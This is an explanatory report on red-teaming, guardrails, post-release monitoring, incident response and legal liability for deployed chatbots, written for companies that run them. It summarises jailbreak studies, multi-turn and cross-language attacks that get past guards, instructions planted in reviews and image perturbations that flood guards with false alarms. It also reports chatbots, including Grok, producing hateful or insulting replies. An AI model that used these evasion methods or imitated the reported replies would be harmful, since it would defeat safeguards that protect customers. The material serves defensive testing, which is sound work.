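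The result of a safety test can depend heavily on the attacker, as it does for GPT-5.6. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with a program that recombines known techniques. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,000.

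The institute's experts did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, writes that the experts found some for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch, a few of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards. But the institute expected more testing to uncover similar attacks. FAR.AI makes the same point about its own prices, which are based on an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of jailbreaks about tenfold.

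Repeating old attacks and trying new ones are both useful if the deployer keeps the two kinds of test separate. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. A retailer can do the same with its regression tests and a few days of a new tester's time. It can then compare releases by how long the tester takes to get an insult from the chatbot.

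### Other languages and longer conversations

All of Young's prompts are in English. A guard's results in one language may not hold in another. Qwen3Guard, for example, missed 9% of hateful cases in English and 77% in Hindi written with Latin letters. The UK AI Security Institute warns that attackers may get past a weaker guard by conversing with a capable model in a language or code that the guard can't interpret. A deployer that upgrades its answering model but keeps its old guard could therefore make the chatbot easier to attack.

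But a chatbot can also be less safe in English than in another language. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, used an LLM to attack four general-purpose assistants in English and French. The LLM obtained harmful content from Gemini 3.5 Flash in 77% of the English attempts and 47% of the French ones. For the other three assistants, the difference between languages could be due to chance. The previous version of Gemini also showed almost no gap, at 57% in English and 60% in French, so a result in one language may not hold after an update.

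Young also sent each prompt on its own, but a customer with a missing parcel may exchange a dozen messages with the chatbot. Attackers can use a long conversation to approach a forbidden subject gradually, so that no single message looks alarming. Steel and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks over several turns succeeded up to 98% of the time against leading models. The rate was 96% against a model that people had considered nearly immune to single-message attacks.

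Their own attacker had up to 20 turns, but ChatGPT typically complied within one or two when asked for a message to bully a child or for help making fake intimate images. Deployers should therefore test both short and long conversations, and the guard should be able to read earlier messages as well as the latest one.

### Documents, images and voice

An and colleagues found that retrieved documents, in their case passages from Wikipedia, can make a model less safe even when nobody intends harm. Their results do not cover passages that an attacker has planted, such as a product review containing instructions for the chatbot, or show how many of the unsafe answers an output guardrail would have stopped. A shop whose chatbot uses reviews has to test both planted instructions and its output guardrail with its own documents.

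Customers also send photographs, for example of a damaged parcel, and a guard that reads only text can't check them. An attacker can deny service by triggering false alarms in guards that do read images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images in ways people can't see, and four guards then rejected 78% to 84% of the legitimate requests that included them. The attack required full access to the guard's internals, which anyone has if the deployer uses a guard that its developer has published.

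Voice adds another source of error. If a telephone assistant's guard reads a transcript, a speech recognition error can turn a slur into a harmless word, or a customer's surname into a slur. The transcript also omits tone of voice, so the guard can't detect mockery that depends on it. Neither Young nor Steel and colleagues tested spoken conversations, and the miss rates of text guards should not be applied to speech.

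### Testing the model instead of the product

Most published scores come from testing a model through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Customers use a finished product, with its own instructions, filters and settings. Wang and colleagues sent the same prompts to the API and product versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

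The gap between API and chat product scores averaged 3.4 points, but it was much larger on some tests. One test used pairs of stories that told a personal conflict from opposite sides to measure whether a model agrees with whoever is speaking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on it in the chat product than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the product (90.8% to 93.9%), so a deployer who chose between them by API score would have picked the model that did worse in the product.

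Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the products' behaviour by adding leaked or published versions of their system prompts to the API requests. The average gap barely changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They couldn't confirm that the API and the product were running exactly the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves. That uncertainty affects customers too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), another audit of chat products, points out that companies make many updates without announcing them, so even a named model can change over time.

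Outside testers sometimes build a copy of a company's chatbot because they can't send thousands of messages to the real one. Harvey and colleagues consider a copy acceptable if the tester knows the underlying model and can obtain the chatbot's instructions, but they advise against using one to judge anything that guardrails are meant to change. Offensive replies are the clearest example, because a copy without the company's filters can show what the model drafts but not what customers receive.

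The McGill audit tested finished products for serious harms. Steel and colleagues chose ten harmful goals in six categories from a Canadian bill on online safety, including inciting hatred and bullying children. They ran 420 attacks, each a whole conversation, and in 145 (35%) the assistant fully produced the harmful content. Each percentage in the table comes from 60 attacks.

| Assistant | Attack success rate through the API | Attack success rate in the consumer product |
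|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

The audit can't show whether OpenAI's extra filters explain why ChatGPT's product looks much safer than its API, because the two ran different models. The product mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5, while the API tests used GPT-5.3-chat. For Claude, the rates of 2% and 7% represent one and four successful attacks, too few to conclude that the product is weaker than the API.

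Meta AI achieved its low rate with a filter that stopped 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message rather than at the harmful request that followed. Steel and colleagues chose not to measure needless refusals because they expect companies to correct them for fear of losing users. A company deploying a customer-service chatbot has to measure them, because a filter that blocks harmless opening messages could make the chatbot useless.

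All four products are general assistants. A company's chatbot, by contrast, usually reaches its model through an API, so the first column is closer to what the company starts with. Steel and colleagues call that level of safety the floor for every application built on the model. However, a company's instructions and documents can push a chatbot below that floor, while a narrow task and good guardrails can make it much safer. Of the harms tested, only hatred and bullying are close to the insults that worry a retailer. Claude and Meta AI produced no hateful content in the 12 attacks on each product that sought it.

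The same attack goal often gave different results on different tries. For 27% of the combinations of goal, language and system, at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed, even though there were at most three attempts. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT. Some of this variation comes from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. A deployer that tests each goal only once will still miss many weaknesses.

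Google released a new version of Gemini Flash during the audit, and Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests on it. The overall success rate of the attacks rose only from 58% to 62%. But successes fell from 10 to 4 out of 12 attempts for attacks seeking self-harm content, and rose from 1 to 6 out of 6 for those seeking material for bullying children. These are small numbers, but a company that compared only the overall rates would have missed both changes.

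## Monitoring, incidents and changes after release

A company's chatbot can change as suddenly as Gemini Flash did during the McGill audit, even after passing every test. After release, the company has to keep measuring how often the chatbot produces offensive outputs, and it needs a plan for responding when that happens.

### What to watch

Standard software monitoring tracks error messages, delays and outages. An offensive reply sent quickly and without errors appears normal on all three measures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify were silent. The true share may be higher, because silent failures are less likely to become public.

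The simplest extra signal is the daily number of flags in each harm category. Suppose a delivery firm's chatbot sends a million replies a year and its guardrail flags 1% of them, or about 27 a day, one of which is usually for hate. If hate flags jump to six one day, the total rises only to about 32, which is within normal daily variation. But six hate flags would happen by chance less than once in a thousand days. A sudden fall also needs explaining, since the guardrail may have stopped working.

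User reports can reveal failures that no guardrail flagged, but they are incomplete. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimated how often users saw posts that broke its rules. The estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report content they went looking for. Similarly, a prankster who gets a chatbot to swear is more likely to post the reply than to report it. Customers who get politely worded but worse service than others can't report it, because they have no way of knowing.

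The deployer therefore also has to read a sample of conversations, including some that nobody flagged or reported.

### Why flagged messages can't reveal the miss rate

Reviewing flagged replies shows how many flags were right, but not how many offensive replies the guardrail missed. Suppose staff review all the flags from a million replies and find 80 offensive ones. If the guardrail let through another 20, its miss rate is 20%. If it let through 2,000, its miss rate is 96%, yet the flagged replies would be the same. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail built for live AI agents, states that the block rate in its logs is not an estimate of the miss rate or the false alarm rate, which require independently judged examples.

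If staff now read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies and find nothing offensive, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the rate of offensive replies among those not flagged. A million unflagged replies could therefore still include about 1,000 offensive ones. If the guardrails caught 80, they could have missed anywhere from none to about 93% of all offensive replies.

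At half a minute per reply, this audit takes 25 hours. To lower the bound to 20 offensive replies per million, staff would have to read 150,000 replies without finding an offensive one, which would take 1,250 hours.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Staff can find more offensive replies in the same time by concentrating on those the guardrail almost flagged. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 10,000 of the million unflagged replies scored at least 0.1. The firm reads 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest, with these invented results:

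| Guardrail score | Unflagged replies | Replies read | Replies each one represents | Offensive replies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate the number of misses, the firm weights each offensive reply by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1/π

Here π is the chance that the audit would select a given reply, and the sum covers the offensive replies found. Each of the four had a one-in-five chance of selection, so each counts as five and the total is 20. Without the weights, four in 3,000 would give an estimate of about 1,300 misses in a million.

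If there are 20 offensive replies and all scored above 0.1, this audit has a 99% chance of finding at least one, compared with 6% for a purely random sample of 3,000.

However, the firm now knows less about the low-scoring replies. Finding no offensive replies in a sample of 1,000 still leaves an upper bound of 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 of the 990,000. This group may well include veiled insults, because a guardrail that doesn't recognise an insult can give it a very low score. A single offensive reply in the sample would raise the estimated total by 990. The weighted audit is good for finding examples and adjusting the threshold, but the firm also needs a large random sample to put an upper bound on how many offensive replies it could be missing.

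Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest avoid a sharp boundary between groups by giving each post a selection weight equal to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even a post with a score of zero some chance of selection. A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, so its weight would be the score plus the constant. With a constant of 0.01, a reply that scored 0.4 is 37 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scored 0.001, and it counts for a thirty-seventh as much in the estimate.

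Pinterest has an LLM label the sample, which is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. But when violations are rare, the labeller's false alarms can swamp the result. If θ is the true rate, r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f is its false alarm rate, the measured rate is:

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose one reply in 10,000 is offensive, and the labeller recognises 90% of offensive replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000. The firm can solve the equation for the true rate, θ, but if it thinks the false-flag rate, f, is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, its answer will be about twice the true rate.

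For a chatbot, it is safer to have people check the LLM's labels, as in red-teaming. If they read every reply it labels offensive in a sample of 300,000, about 300 would be false alarms, which would take two and a half hours to read. They should also read some of the replies it passes.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose a customer asks a delivery firm's chatbot about a missing parcel, it replies that people on her estate often make false claims, and she posts a screenshot of the reply.

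The firm first has to prevent more such replies. Blocking the phrase is quick but won't stop other wordings. Switching to fixed answers for questions about missing parcels is safer and leaves the rest of the chatbot running. If staff can't quickly tell how far the fault extends, they should shut the LLM down, as DPD did. The firm should decide in advance who may do this, including at night.

Next, staff find out which layers failed. The logs show that the customer's question was harmless, so the input guardrail correctly passed it. The search had retrieved a driver's note that somebody had added to the document store the day before. The model turned the note into a remark about the customer, and the output guardrail scored the reply 0.3, below the 0.5 needed to block it. To confirm the cause, staff rerun the conversation several times with the note and several times without it.

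The firm deletes the drivers' notes and starts checking new documents before adding them. It also trains the output guardrail on similar insinuations. Staff then add this conversation and some new variations to the regression tests and rerun them before turning the full chatbot back on.

Finally, the firm searches its logs for every reply that drew on the notes, whether or not a guardrail flagged it. Suppose it finds 140, and six contain the same insinuation. The firm can apologise to those six customers, explain what happened and investigate their missing parcels properly. The investigation matters because the insinuation may have discouraged them from pursuing a genuine claim.

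### Changes that nobody meant as attacks

The chatbot in this example passed its tests and was not attacked, but someone later changed its documents. GOV.UK Chat's documents change every day, because its search index takes in each page of guidance as the government publishes or updates it, according to GDS.

The supplier can update the model, and OpenAI's successive releases differed widely in how often they produced hateful replies. Someone at the company can also edit the chatbot's instructions, which can have worse results than most attacks.

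xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to a change in its system. Grok replies to public posts on X, often in threads where people are already insulting each other, and a customer-service chatbot would rarely face those conditions. But a company running one could mismanage a change in the same way.

According to the company's statement, quoted by Engadget, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added a set of obsolete instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. By removing and varying parts of the instructions, they traced the cause to three passages. These were a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

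xAI said these instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. xAI then removed the instructions, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

According to the full statement, copied on the page *groks instructies*, xAI tests changes to Grok before release, including against the range of people who use X. The faulty update was in code that runs before the chatbot, so perhaps nobody treated it as a change to Grok. Before switching Grok back on, xAI simulated the threads that had triggered the replies, which is a sensible regression test.

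The company's account is detailed, but no outsider has confirmed it, and it doesn't explain why no later check stopped the posts. BBC's *Musk's AI firm deletes posts after chatbot praises Hitler* reports that xAI said at the time it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that its output check had been missing or too weak. The incident was the second such failure in two months. In May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt for Grok's posts about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

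### Version pinning and its limits

A deployer can protect itself against some changes by version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever the supplier currently offers under that name. In October 2025, for example, GOV.UK Chat's record listed a version of Claude Sonnet 4 whose identifier included the date 14 May 2025. The deployer can then test a newer version before switching to it.

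Pinning a model version only postpones the change, because suppliers eventually retire old models. It also leaves the deployer with the old model's weaknesses while attackers find new jailbreaks. Pinning keeps only the model constant, so the supplier may still change the filters around it, and the deployer's own staff may change the instructions or documents. According to xAI, the faulty Grok update had nothing to do with the underlying model, so pinning would not have prevented it.

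The deployer needs version control for everything that affects a reply. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that diagnose faults in recommendation software. The system stores its prompts in numbered versions that engineers can restore, and retests them before each model upgrade. A named person is responsible for every change. If a chatbot's logs also record the versions behind each reply, staff can quickly see what changed just before an incident.

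A new guardrail policy can first run in the background on live messages while the old policy still makes the decisions. Staff then review the messages on which the two disagree. This review will expose a rule that blocks too many complaints, but it will miss an insult that both policies allow.

### Who answers for a chatbot's words

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which concerned false information, not offence. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website ruled out the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and flew at full price, and Air Canada refused him the refund.

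In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada denied liability for its chatbot's information, in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

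This was a small-claims decision and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also rests on negligent misrepresentation, which requires someone to rely on a misleading statement and lose something as a result. A customer insulted by a chatbot would usually need a different legal basis for a claim.

A higher court reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a German provider of cosmetic treatments, had falsely said that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the company from making the claims. The association has published the judgment.

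The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had received only correct information. But after the association's warning letter, the company had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The court treated these easy changes as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have made them before launch. The changes did not end the case because the company had refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims.

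The court explicitly left open whether a company is responsible for replies that a user provokes with leading questions. This may be the most important question for offensive output, since users like DPD's customer ask for the insults. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

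Another German ruling is more closely related to offensive outputs. A Munich court held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams. It rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. The editors' summary of the ruling, LG München I (2026), covers unlawful expressions of opinion about companies as well as false statements of fact. The case concerns a search engine, but a chatbot that defames a competitor could raise a similar issue.

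DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States, though a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The law firm sees a possible trend towards strict liability, under which a company is responsible however careful it was. Strict liability would go further than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. A deployer with records of its tests, audits and repairs would have more evidence of such care than Air Canada offered.

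### Publishing failures

Companies usually explain a chatbot's failure only after someone else has made it public. DPD blamed an error after an update, Tencent blamed a rare anomaly, and xAI published the lines of the chatbot's instructions that it held responsible. None of the three companies said in its explanation how often the chatbot had produced offensive replies.

Databases kept by outsiders fill part of the gap, but they contain some errors. For example, the OECD's entry *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, lists the doctors as liable, although the court ruled against their company.

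Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies should have to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain how it detects such output and state how often users encountered it. The company would also describe its safeguards and how well they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost, the legal risk and the damage to their reputations, but reply that exposing poor safeguards is the purpose of such reports.

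They also argue that reporting is affordable because a company only has to analyse a small sample. That is true of common harms, such as wrong medical advice. But when insults are rare, a company could check 3,000 replies and truthfully report that it found none, even though hundreds had reached customers. Reports should therefore include the sample size, how the sample was selected and the upper bound on the rate of insults, because otherwise a company that barely looks for insults will appear safer than one that searches thoroughly.

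Narayanan and Kapoor consider reports most important for general assistants and for high-risk uses such as medicine and hiring. A small shop's chatbot is neither, and an annual audit might cost the shop more than the audit is worth. A company that supplies chatbots to thousands of shops could more reasonably publish figures for all of them.

### The privacy cost

Audits require staff to read conversations that are almost all innocent. A customer who writes to a delivery firm may mention her address, an illness or the racist abuse she suffered from a driver. A firm that stored only flagged conversations would protect most customers' privacy, but it could not measure what share of offensive outputs its guardrails miss.

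GOV.UK Chat stores encrypted questions and answers for 12 months, and only authorised members of its AI team can read them. The team also logs access to its administration system. A private company could store less by selecting conversations for audit as replies go out, keeping those longer and deleting the rest after a few weeks. It would still have recent logs to consult after an incident. For routine monitoring, it can keep counts and scores without the text, as *Persona Guardrail* does.

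Some contracts and privacy rules forbid staff to read live conversations. For such cases, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether another model could judge a guardrail's decisions. The tests used 13 public datasets, mostly of jailbreaks, hidden instructions and other attacks, on which three guard models missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs on average. When given ten labelled examples from other datasets, GPT-5.4 was 84% accurate in judging whether the weakest guard was right, compared with 58% for assuming that the guard was always right.

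For Qwen3Guard, the most accurate version of the method beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. In a stricter arrangement that Faulkner and colleagues also tested, the judging model received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of the text and detected just 14% to 29% of the guards' errors. A deployer that lets neither people nor models read its conversations therefore has little chance of finding the insults its guardrails miss. It could ask customers for permission to read theirs, but those who consent may not be the customers its chatbot offends.
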